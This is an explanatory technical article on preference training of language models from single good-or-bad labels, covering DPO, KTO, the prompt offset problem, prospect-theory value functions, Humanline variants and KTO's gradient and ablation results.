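# Preference learning from unpaired good-or-bad labels: KTO, binary classifiers and negative-only training

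## Single labelled answers and the missing comparison

Preference learning is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, that uses feedback on the model's answers to make good answers more likely and bad answers less likely. Most methods use comparisons, in which a rater marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then makes that answer more likely relative to the other. A smaller group of methods uses only one answer per prompt, labelled good or bad. This data is called unpaired or binary feedback, and its two labels are "desirable" and "undesirable".

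Single labels are attractive because they are more plentiful than comparisons. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that comparisons mostly come from paid raters, while a product's users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down at a much larger scale. Ordinary usage logs also hold only one answer per prompt. Richemond and colleagues also expect comparisons to get harder as models improve, because the rater then has to tell two strong answers apart. The drawback of a single label is that it leaves an unknown quantity in the training problem, which a comparison would remove.

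### The model, the reference model and the implied reward

A language model assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every possible answer y to a prompt x. It works one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition. For any one prompt, the probabilities form a distribution over answers and sum to one, so if one answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely.

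Training usually starts with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same prediction task on example answers, typically instructions with suitable responses, until the model imitates them. SFT can only raise the probability of the text it trains on, so it cannot directly use a bad answer. Preference training comes next, and most methods begin it by freezing a copy of the model. This copy, called the reference model or π_ref, is the fixed baseline for measuring how much the model changes during training.

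The measure of change for a single answer is the implied reward:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The logarithm is natural, so the implied reward is measured in nats. It is zero for every answer at the first step of training, 0.69 for an answer whose probability has since doubled, and −0.69 for one whose probability has halved. In *KTO*, the paper that introduced the best-known unpaired method, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) expect the implied reward to rise for desirable answers and fall for undesirable ones as training proceeds.

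The average implied reward over the trained model's own answers is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. It measures how far the trained model as a whole has drifted from the reference model, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

With these pieces one can state the objective behind most preference training, paired or not. Suppose each answer has some true reward R(x, y), a number for how good it is. The aim is to find the model that maximizes

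average of R(x, y) over the model's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is there because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, maximizing reward alone can make the model worse in other ways, such as making its text less grammatical. The factor β (beta) controls how far the model can move from the reference model for a given gain in reward, with a larger β keeping it closer.

### The paired loss

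Nobody observes R directly. Raters can say which of two answers they prefer, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links such choices to rewards. It puts the probability that a rater prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%.

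The older procedure first fits a separate reward model to these choices and then trains the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues replaced both steps with one loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, is now the standard for paired data:

DPO loss = −log σ( β r(x, y_w) − β r(x, y_l) )

The loss comes from solving the objective above exactly, which expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. It falls when the implied reward of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the other answer. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, it does not change if both drop by the same amount.

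### Two data formats

TRL, a widely used training library from the company Hugging Face, stores the two kinds of data under different field names, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lays out. Here they are on one invented prompt:

| | Paired preference | Unpaired feedback |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? |
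| answer fields | chosen: "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." rejected: "Until it's done." | completion: "Until it's done." |
| label | none needed: the field names carry the preference | False |

The paired record ranks the first answer above the second, but doesn't show whether either is good. The unpaired record labels one answer as bad without showing what a good one would look like.

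Good-or-bad labels come from several sources and do not all mean the same thing. The most obvious source is user ratings, where one can set the reward to 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. This does not guarantee that real ratings work well as training data.

Most good-or-bad labels used in research have come from preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues took standard preference datasets and labelled every preferred answer desirable and every other answer undesirable, turning n pairs into 2n single examples. They rightly call the assumption behind this naive, since the better of two poor answers is still labelled desirable. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* splits paired datasets in the same way automatically. Splitting pairs also gives each prompt equal numbers of good and bad examples, whereas natural ratings may give a prompt only one kind. To get closer to natural data, Ethayarajh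 and colleagues used only one answer per prompt in some experiments.

Scores are a third source of good-or-bad labels. When raters grade answers on a scale, answers above a threshold count as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme scores. Automatic checkers can also supply labels, since a program passes or fails its tests without being compared with another program. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train on coding problems from LeetCode, where the natural reward is the share of test cases that a solution passes. A cut-off on that share turns it into a good-or-bad label.

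### The prompt offset

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in its standard form:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of all those products for the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

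R(x, y) = β r(x, y) + β log Z(x)

with r here the implied reward under the optimal model. This is the source of the name "implied reward": scaled by β, it equals the true reward apart from the last term. That term is the prompt offset. It depends on the prompt and not on the answer.

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore changes only the offset. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows formally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal model. The optimal model determines the reward only up to an offset for each prompt.

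A small example shows what this does to single labels. Take the egg question as an easy prompt and "Why does my sourdough collapse in the oven?" as a hard one. Suppose each has just two possible answers, a careful one and a hasty one, which the reference model gives with equal probability. On the easy prompt even a hasty answer is of some use, so the rewards are 5 and 4. On the hard prompt they are 2 and 1, three units lower throughout. With β = 1 the formulas give:

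| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implied reward | Prompt offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg (easy) | careful | 5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 4.62 |
| Egg (easy) | hasty | 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.62 | 4.62 |
| Sourdough (hard) | careful | 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| Sourdough (hard) | hasty | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.62 | 1.62 |

The optimal model behaves identically on the two prompts, and the three-unit difference comes entirely from the offset. This does not harm paired training, because the careful answer scores one unit higher than the other on both prompts. The offset cancels in the subtraction, so DPO can be trained without knowing it.

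Suppose users instead rate single answers, pressing thumbs-up whenever the true reward exceeds 3. Both egg answers get a good label and both sourdough answers a bad one. If the dataset happens to contain the hasty egg answer, labelled good, and the careful sourdough answer, labelled bad, a loss that pushes good answers up and bad answers down will raise the probability of the first and lower that of the second. But in the optimal model, the hasty egg answer should fall from 50% to 27%, and the careful sourdough answer should rise from 50% to 73%. Even when users rate accurately, their labels mix the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the prompt.

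A baseline set to each prompt's own offset separates the two. The hasty egg answer then scores 4 − 4.62, which is negative, and the careful sourdough answer scores 2 − 1.62, which is positive, so both signs are now right. A single baseline of 3 for all prompts would give both the wrong sign. Richemond and colleagues show that one constant can be enough, but only when the right level is the same for every prompt.

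The obvious remedy is to compute the offset, but this is very hard because the offset depends on Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. Matrenok and colleagues rewrite Z(x) as the average of exp(R/β) over answers from the reference model. Estimating that average by sampling is impractical because rare answers with high rewards dominate it. They calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples.

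Richemond and colleagues try to remove the offset from the loss, but meet a different obstacle. They choose the best possible offset for the current model, which leaves the variance, across answers to the same prompt, of the gap between the true reward and the scaled implied reward. Estimating that variance requires at least two answers per prompt. With two, the resulting loss is close to a paired one, so the method again relies on comparing answers.

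Because a single labelled answer comes with no second answer to compare it to, every unpaired method needs a baseline from somewhere else. KTO subtracts a reference point, shared by many examples, from each answer's score. Training a good/bad classifier with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no predictions, also requires choosing which score counts as zero.

Paired data also has drawbacks. The subtraction that removes the offset also removes information about how good the answers were. Matrenok and colleagues point out that both answers in a pair may be better than anything the model currently produces, yet a paired loss can still lower the probability of one of them. They also note that paired training often lowers the probabilities of both answers, which shifts probability to answers outside the data. A single label carries some absolute information, but it is hard to interpret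 without knowing what was normal for that prompt.

### Conditional fine-tuning

Conditional supervised fine-tuning, an earlier approach, uses no explicit baseline. Each training answer carries a control token that marks it as good or bad, and the model learns to imitate all the answers, including the bad ones. When the model is in use, the operator supplies the token for good. Ethayarajh and colleagues take the method from Korbak and colleagues (2023), who had found it better than unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted text.

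The method needs no separate baseline because the label is part of the input and the loss is ordinary next-token prediction. By Bayes' rule, a model that imitates perfectly would, when given the marker for good, assign each answer its usual probability multiplied by its chance of a good label and divided by the share of good labels for that prompt. This division acts as a baseline. However, the marker has little effect on prompts where nearly every answer gets a good label. If the ratings in the example are made noisier, with the chance of a thumbs-up equal to σ(R − 3), the marker for good raises the probability of the careful answer from 50% to 69% on the sourdough prompt but only to 55% on the egg prompt. The method also has no β to strengthen the effect.

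Ethayarajh and colleagues compared conditional fine-tuning with DPO on Pythia and Llama models from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the example answers meant for SFT. DPO did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Because DPO trains on pairs of answers and conditional fine-tuning trains on single answers, the test doesn't show how much of any difference came from the comparisons and how much from the loss.

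## Prospect theory and the family of human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO with conditional fine-tuning as part of a larger test. They suspected that DPO worked well partly because its loss resembles the way people judge gains and losses, as described by prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk from behavioural economics. In prospect theory, people judge every outcome against a baseline, which doesn't have to be a second outcome. This makes the theory a natural starting point when there is only one answer to judge.

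### The value function

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it thirteen years later. For the revision, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money, and fitted a value function to the choices. With the median estimates it reads:

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain

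v(x) = −2.25 · |x|^0.88 if x is a loss

Here x is the change in dollars from the reference point, which is often what the person already has. Gaining 100 dollars has a felt value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. Losing 100 dollars has a felt value of −2.25 times that, or about −129.5. The units are arbitrary, but the loss weighs 2.25 times as much as the equal gain, which is called loss aversion.

The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity. A gain of 200 dollars is worth about 105.9, less than twice the 57.5 for a gain of 100 dollars, and losing a second 100 dollars hurts less than losing the first. The curve is therefore S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses, and steepest near the reference point.

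The reference point determines whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss, and so which half of the curve applies. Someone who expects no bonus and gets 200 dollars has a gain of 200, with a subjective value of 105.9. Someone who was counting on 300 dollars and gets the same 200 has a loss of 100, with a subjective value of −129.5.

People also distort probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe this with a weighting function:

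w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

*Advances in Prospect Theory* estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, where γ = 1 would mean no distortion of probabilities. A 1% chance of a gain then counts as about 5.5%, and an 80% chance as about 61%. The paper also reports that people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely, and that this pattern reverses when the chances are small.

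*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 100 dollars and a 20% chance of losing 100. Its expected value is 60 dollars, yet most people would trade it for a much smaller sure sum. That sum is about 30 dollars under the 1992 value function alone, and about 2 dollars when the weighting function is added.

When there are several possible gains, the function applies to cumulative probabilities, the chances of doing at least this well. Suppose a gamble pays 50 dollars with probability 0.6 and 100 dollars with probability 0.2. The chance of at least 50 dollars is 0.8, and the chance of at least 100 is 0.2. If a person perceives these chances as 0.8 and 0.3, the 100-dollar prize gets a weight of 0.3 and the 50-dollar prize gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The extreme outcome then has more weight than its probability of 0.2, and the moderate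 one has less than its probability of 0.6.

### The definition of a human-aware loss

To apply this to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced dollars with implied reward. They defined a family of losses, which they named human-aware losses or HALOs, in the following way. Take the implied reward of an answer, multiplied if necessary by a positive factor. Subtract a reference point, which is the average of the same quantity over answers y′ drawn from some distribution Q. Apply a value function v to the difference:

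human value = v( r(x, y) − average of r(x, y′) over y′ from Q )

A loss is human-aware if it equals the average over the data of a coefficient *a* times this human value, plus a constant. The coefficient is negative for a desirable answer, so a lower loss means a higher value. Q supplies the missing comparison, and the designer of the loss chooses Q.

DPO fits the definition of a human-aware loss if the rejected answer is treated as part of the prompt. Q then puts all its weight on that rejected answer, the positive factor is β, the coefficient is −1 and the value function is log σ. In prospect-theory terms, the rejected answer is the reference point for the preferred one. The shape of log σ matches the 1992 curve only in part. Relative to a gap of zero, a scaled gap of +1 raises the value by 0.38 and a gap of −1 lowers it by 0.62, which resembles loss aversion. Unlike the 1992 curve, however,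 log σ is also concave for losses, so the value keeps falling at nearly its maximum rate as losses grow large.

Neither conditional fine-tuning nor SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), a paired method from Zhao and colleagues (2023), uses a human-aware loss. SLiC penalizes the model unless the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the other by a set margin, and adds an ordinary imitation term. If the trained model and the reference model are the same, every implied reward is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model that is. The losses of these two methods still vary with the model, because they use its probabilities without dividing by the reference model's.

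The definition has changed since the paper came out. In the 2024 version, v had to be non-decreasing everywhere and concave for gains, and the coefficient had to be +1 or −1. The current text drops concavity and accepts any nonzero coefficient, so unequal weights for desirable and undesirable examples can now be applied outside the value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues say their revisions leave the theoretical claims unchanged, but the looser definition admits more losses.

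PPO-Clip, a standard reinforcement learning loss, shows how loose the definition of a human-aware loss has become. It multiplies each token's probability ratio, new over old, by a score for how good the token was, and caps the effect once the ratio moves too far. Below the cap, the curve is exponential when plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, so it bends upwards. This is hard to reconcile with concavity for gains, but the current definition doesn't require concavity.

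PPO-Clip also has no explicit reference point, so the current proof constructs one. The average implied reward is never negative over the trained model's own answers and never positive over the reference model's, so there is always a mixture of the two over which it averages exactly zero, and the proof takes that mixture as Q. The same construction works for whole answers, so a loss with no baseline can count as having a reference point of zero. Membership in the family is therefore very weak evidence that a loss has dealt with the prompt offset.

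Human value does capture how satisfied a user is with each answer, which pairwise comparisons leave out. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a prompt offset, which affects neither the preferences nor the optimal model, can change the human values if the reference point stays fixed. In the earlier example, with a logistic value function, β = 1 and a reference point of 3, the two egg answers have values of 0.88 and 0.73 and the two sourdough answers 0.27 and 0.12. A rater comparing answers would behave identically on the two prompts, even though one user was satisfied with both answers and the other with neither.

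### Testing the family

The main evidence that the family matters is the larger test, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses (DPO and an offline form of PPO-Clip) with two losses from outside the family (conditional fine-tuning and SLiC). They used the same four Pythia and three Llama models, with data from three public feedback datasets.

Comparing four losses showed the same pattern as comparing two, and the human-aware losses had a significant lead only in models with at least 13 billion parameters. Only the two largest Llama models trained with human-aware losses won at least half of their comparisons with the example answers.

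The offline PPO result is more surprising. PPO normally generates new answers during training and scores them with a learned reward model. Here it used the fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for a preferred answer and −1 for the other. It still matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that even very crude rewards can be useful in a loss of the right form.

The method needed some engineering to reach that result. It kept the reference model fixed and let each token's ratio range from 0.25 to 4, where a typical range is 0.8 to 1.2. It also added a KL penalty and kept the errors of the network that predicts future reward from flowing back into the language model.

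This is weak evidence for a claim about a whole family of losses. Every significant gap comes from two sizes of Llama, and the Pythia models stop at 12 billion parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of the model series. It also compares only two losses in the family with two outside it. Both losses in the family measure change against a reference model and neither of the others does, which could explain the result without any psychology. The experiment also used a modified version of SLiC, which applied the imitation term to the SFT data instead of samples from the reference model. Finally, GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. In a separate check on Mistral-7B models, human raters agreed with it on about two thirds of individual comparisons.

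### Humanline and probability weighting

The original family of losses uses prospect theory's value function but ignores its probability weighting. Liu and colleagues add the weighting to explain why online training, in which the current model writes the answers it learns from, usually beats offline training on a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. They propose that the advantage depends on how people perceive the model's range of likely answers. Samples from the current model come closer to that perceived range than answers from a weaker or stronger model do.

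The mathematical step is a bound. Let ω be the perceived distribution over outcomes, S the distribution in the training data, and V the largest size the value function can reach. Then

error in estimated utility ≤ V · √(2 · KL(ω ‖ S))

Data close to human perception therefore guarantees a small error, but the bound doesn't show that more distant data must do worse. It also applies only to bounded value functions, which include KTO's logistic function but not DPO's log σ.

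If that account is right, one could use data from any source selectively, so that it resembles what people perceive. Liu and colleagues do this by making two changes to an existing loss, and call the result the humanline variant of that loss.

The first change is to update the reference model during training. Every k steps, after computing the loss but before changing the trained model, the program copies the trained model's weights into the reference model. At k = 1 the reference model is always one step behind, so the implied reward measures only very recent change. Copying the weights after the update instead makes the two models identical, and when Liu and colleagues tested a version of this, it did much worse.

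The second change limits each token's ratio of trained-model to reference-model probability before it enters the loss. The limits can be asymmetric, although the best setting for following instructions was symmetric in logarithms, from −1.5 to 1.5, which allows ratios from 0.22 to 4.48. A token outside the limits contributes nothing to the update. In KTO, the limits also apply to the answers used to estimate the reference point.

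In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with KTO, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. A reward model scored the answers for both the online and offline data. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first number in each cell is corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, and the second is the raw rate.

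| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.40 / 14.13 | 22.19 / 14.70 | 22.45 / 19.47 |
| DPO | 18.07 / 16.07 | 24.82 / 20.18 | 24.96 / 22.99 |
| GRPO | 15.52 / 12.61 | 25.24 / 18.11 | 25.05 / 18.82 |

On the corrected measure, online training scores 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, and the humanline variants close the gap. The raw rates are less favourable, especially for KTO, which gains barely half a point while its answers become 15% shorter. With offline answers from a different model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, humanline KTO reached a raw rate of 20.30, slightly above the online figure. Offline training's shortfall therefore depends on the data as well as the loss.

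Liu and colleagues also tested mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and drew new answers 64 times less often than usual. Ordinary GRPO got significantly worse, while the humanline variant matched fully online training at 59.3% on the MATH500 test. The reference model had to be updated less often, with k between 12 and 24, because training collapsed at k = 1. On the instruction-following task, offline humanline GRPO took less than a sixth as long as online GRPO.

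Liu and colleagues say that the method doesn't work well with all data. When they trained the larger Gemma-2-27B-Instruct with the humanline variant of DPO, it reached a corrected win rate of 56.27% using answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 67.45% using answers from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Online training reached 66.49%, so only the second dataset matched it, and the raw win rate with that dataset was still lower, at 61.37% against 74.22% for online training.

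They suggest checking data in advance by its probability under the reference model. The least probable quarter of their offline answers, with an average token log-probability between −1.03 and −0.36, gave significantly worse results than the rest, probably because the limits on token ratios discard more of the signal from such answers.

### From money to text

The humanline results are useful whether or not the psychology behind them is right, and they don't test that psychology very directly. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Liu and colleagues justify that step by arguing that the standard for judging a model changes as the model does. This argument is about reference points and has little to do with probability weighting.

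The limits on token ratios are more closely connected to the theory. Liu and colleagues first describe a random rule for rejecting tokens, in which the human weighting exponent γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls the randomness. They then generalize the rule and recover the clipping in PPO and GRPO as a limiting case. But that limit requires the parameter that started out as γ to grow without bound, far outside the human range. The result shows that clipping belongs to a broad class of rules, one of which has a psychological interpretation.

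A loss can be human-aware and still perform badly. A straight line counts as a value function under either version of the definition, but a KTO variant that used one scored 6.1 on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, where standard KTO scored 52.6. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't claim that every human-aware loss is good, and say that the best choice depends on the setting.

The deeper objection is that these losses apply the value function to the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, which no user ever sees. Tversky and Kahneman studied sums of money, which their subjects could see and compare. At the first training step, every answer has an implied reward of zero, however much a user likes it. The value function may still be a good choice for training, but experiments on gambling give little reason to expect that.

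Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text, and they leave open which curve and reference point would describe that perception better. Liu and colleagues likewise list applying prospect theory to text instead of money as a limitation, and say that measuring human perception across so many possible answers is intractable.

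## The KTO loss step by step

Ethayarajh and colleagues derived the KTO loss from prospect theory for answers that are labelled individually. Each example consists of a prompt, an answer and a label, and the loss compares the answer's implied reward with a reference point. Training is meant to move the rewards of good answers above that point and those of bad answers below it.

### Assembling the loss

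The calculation starts with the implied reward r. If an answer has a log-probability of −95 under the trained model and −100 under the reference model, r is 5 nats, which means the answer is about 148 times as likely as it was before training.

The training program then subtracts the reference point z0, the level of implied reward that counts as neither gain nor loss, from r. If z0 is 2, an answer with r = 5 has a gain of 3 nats. In theory z0 is the KL divergence between the two models, so it can't be negative. The program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, then treats it as a constant for the rest of the calculation.

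The logistic function σ turns this gain or loss into a value:

desirable answer: value = λ_D · σ( β (r − z0) )

undesirable answer: value = λ_U · σ( β (z0 − r) )

The factor β determines how soon the curve flattens, and the class weights λ_D and λ_U determine how much desirable and undesirable answers count. KTO reverses the subtraction for undesirable answers, so a high value means success under either label.

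The loss for an example is its class weight minus its value. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a different preference loss, writes out the result for each label:

desirable answer: loss = λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β (r − z0) ) ]

undesirable answer: loss = λ_U · σ( β (r − z0) )

Training minimizes the average of these losses over the dataset. With both class weights at 1, each loss lies between 0 and 1. At the first training step the two models are identical, so r and z0 are both zero and every example has a loss of 0.5.

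*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) still starts from this form of the loss for its labels on whole outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that isn't equivalent. It multiplies only the implied reward by β and then subtracts the full KL divergence. With β = 0.1 and a divergence of 2, this moves the neutral point from r = 2 to r = 20, so an answer would have to become about 485 million times as likely before it counted as a gain.

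### Changes to the 1992 value function

Tversky and Kahneman's value function raises gains and losses to the power 0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this exponent makes training numerically unstable, so they replaced the power function with the logistic function, which is also concave for gains and convex for losses. They don't explain the instability further, but the likely reason is that every example in KTO starts training at exactly zero, where the power function is steepest. The slope of x^0.88 is 0.88 · x^(−0.12), which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

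The replacement also changes the curve far from the reference point. Leaving loss aversion aside, the 1992 curve is still about 70% as steep at a distance of 62 as it is at a distance of 3, while the logistic curve with β = 0.1 is less than 1% as steep. Because the logistic curve is almost flat at large distances, very large gains and losses barely affect training. This flattening is central to how KTO works, and it doesn't come from the 1992 estimates.

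KTO also changes how losses are weighted. The original function multiplies them by 2.25 to model loss aversion, while KTO uses two class weights instead, both 1 by default. Because the logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, KTO has no loss aversion by default. With β = 0.1, a desirable answer 10 nats above the reference point has a value of 0.73 and one 10 nats below it has a value of 0.27, equally far from the neutral value of 0.5.

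Descriptions of KTO often present it as treating the two labels asymmetrically by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but gives 1.0 as the default for both weights. Hugging Face says KTO weights the two labels asymmetrically to reflect loss aversion, but the weights in its own trainer are equal unless the user changes them.

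KTO's weights depend on the label, while prospect theory's factor depends on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss, so even unequal weights do not quite reproduce loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the two approaches would coincide if training ended with every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. During training, however, a desirable answer can be below the reference point and still carry the weight λ_D. They suggest a version in which λ_D is higher for such answers, but leave it to future work.

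### The gradient

The gradient is the direction and size of the change in the loss as the model's parameters change, and training moves the parameters against it. To derive it, let z = r − z0 and take a desirable answer, whose loss is λ_D · [1 − σ(βz)]. The logistic function has the derivative σ · (1 − σ), so by the chain rule

change in loss per unit of z = −λ_D · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz))

The remaining step is to see how z depends on the parameters. The reference model is frozen, and KTO treats z0 as a constant when it computes the gradient, which Ethayarajh and colleagues do to keep training stable. Only log π(y|x), the answer's log-probability under the trained model, is left to vary. The full gradient is therefore

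desirable answer: −λ_D · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · ∇ log π(y|x)

undesirable answer: +λ_U · β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) points in the direction in which the answer's log-probability rises fastest. Supervised fine-tuning follows this direction with a weight of 1 for every answer. KTO gives each answer its own weight and, for undesirable answers, reverses the direction.

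Apart from the class weight, the weight on the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)). The product σ · (1 − σ) is largest when σ is one half, so the weight peaks at β/4 when the answer is exactly at the reference point, z = 0. It falls equally on both sides and approaches zero far away. Ethayarajh and colleagues state this as a formal result, assuming the size of that gradient stays bounded.

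The fading does no harm when a desirable answer is far above the reference point, or an undesirable one far below it, because the model has already learned the label. But KTO also mostly ignores examples where the model's score strongly contradicts the label, with a desirable answer far below the reference point or an undesirable one far above it. This protects training from some wrong labels, at the risk of also ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn.

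The gradient also shows that the label alone decides whether KTO raises or lowers an answer's probability, with desirable answers going up and undesirable ones going down. The reference point z0 changes only the strength of the push. KTO would therefore push up the hasty egg answer from the earlier example for any value of z0, even though that answer had a good label only because its prompt was easy.

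### A worked example

This example uses β = 0.1 and z0 = 2, with both class weights set to 1. The table shows three answers at one point during training and each one's weight in the gradient.

| Label | Implied reward r | β(r − z0) | Value | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.024 |
| Undesirable | −8 | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.020 |
| Desirable | −60 | −6.2 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.0002 |

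The desirable answer with r = 5 is slightly above the reference point, so its weight is almost at the maximum of 0.025 and training keeps raising its probability. The undesirable answer with r = −8 is 10 nats below the reference point, so its weight falls to about four fifths of the maximum, but training still lowers its probability.

The desirable answer with r = −60 has almost the largest loss possible, yet its weight is less than a hundredth of the weight at r = 5. DPO instead gives the largest weights to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. Its loss is −log σ(gap), where gap is the scaled gap between the two answers, and its weight is β · σ(−gap). For a pair with a scaled gap of −6.2, that weight is 0.0998, which is close to DPO's maximum of 0.1 and about 500 times KTO's weight at r = −60.

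KTO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens without dividing by the length of the answer. An implied reward of −60 means that the whole answer has become about 10^26 times less likely, but over 300 tokens it comes to −0.2 per token, which makes each token on average about 18% less likely. Long answers therefore reach the flat parts of the curve after fairly small changes to each token.

The loss also depends on z0. Suppose the implied reward of the first answer rises from 5 to 15, but the model's general drift also raises z0 from 2 to 12. The gain is still 3 nats and the loss is still 0.43. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this is how KTO discourages blunt changes, because the model has to learn what makes an answer desirable to raise its reward without raising the KL divergence. The gradient supports only a weaker version of this claim. KTO treats z0 as a constant when computing the gradient,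 so no term favours a lower divergence, and an answer whose reward rises along with z0 keeps receiving nearly the full push.

A positive z0 also makes undesirable answers saturate sooner. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to half its maximum when r is 17.6 nats from the reference point. With z0 = 2, this happens at r = −15.6 for an undesirable answer and at r = 19.6 for a desirable one.

### What beta controls

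In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty in the training objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduce it into KTO as part of the value function, where it represents the degree of risk aversion. A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner, which in prospect theory describes a person who avoids risk more strongly among gains and seeks it more strongly among losses. They find that in practice β limits how far the model drifts from the reference model, much as it does in DPO.

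The gradient shows how it can do that without an explicit penalty. The table, derived from the weight formula, shows how far an answer can move before KTO largely stops pushing it.

| β | Maximum weight | Distance from z0 at half the maximum | Distance from z0 at 1% of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 176 nats | 599 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 17.6 nats | 60 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.5 nats | 12 nats |

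With β = 0.5, the push is almost gone after a change of 12 nats. With β = 0.01, it stays close to full strength over a much wider range, and the model can move further. A low β therefore also gives hard examples more influence. This is why Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering β and training for more epochs (passes through the data) when KTO underfits, meaning it fails to learn real patterns in the data.

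### Removing the parts one at a time

To find out which parts of the loss matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with altered versions of KTO. Each model started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a derivative of Mistral-7B that had already gone through SFT, and trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with synthetic ratings. The table gives scores in percent on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard, BBH), multilingual question answering (TydiQA) and instruction following (AlpacaEval 2).

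| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| No reference point (z0 = 0) | 58.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Concave value function | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Linear value function | 57.3 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
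| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

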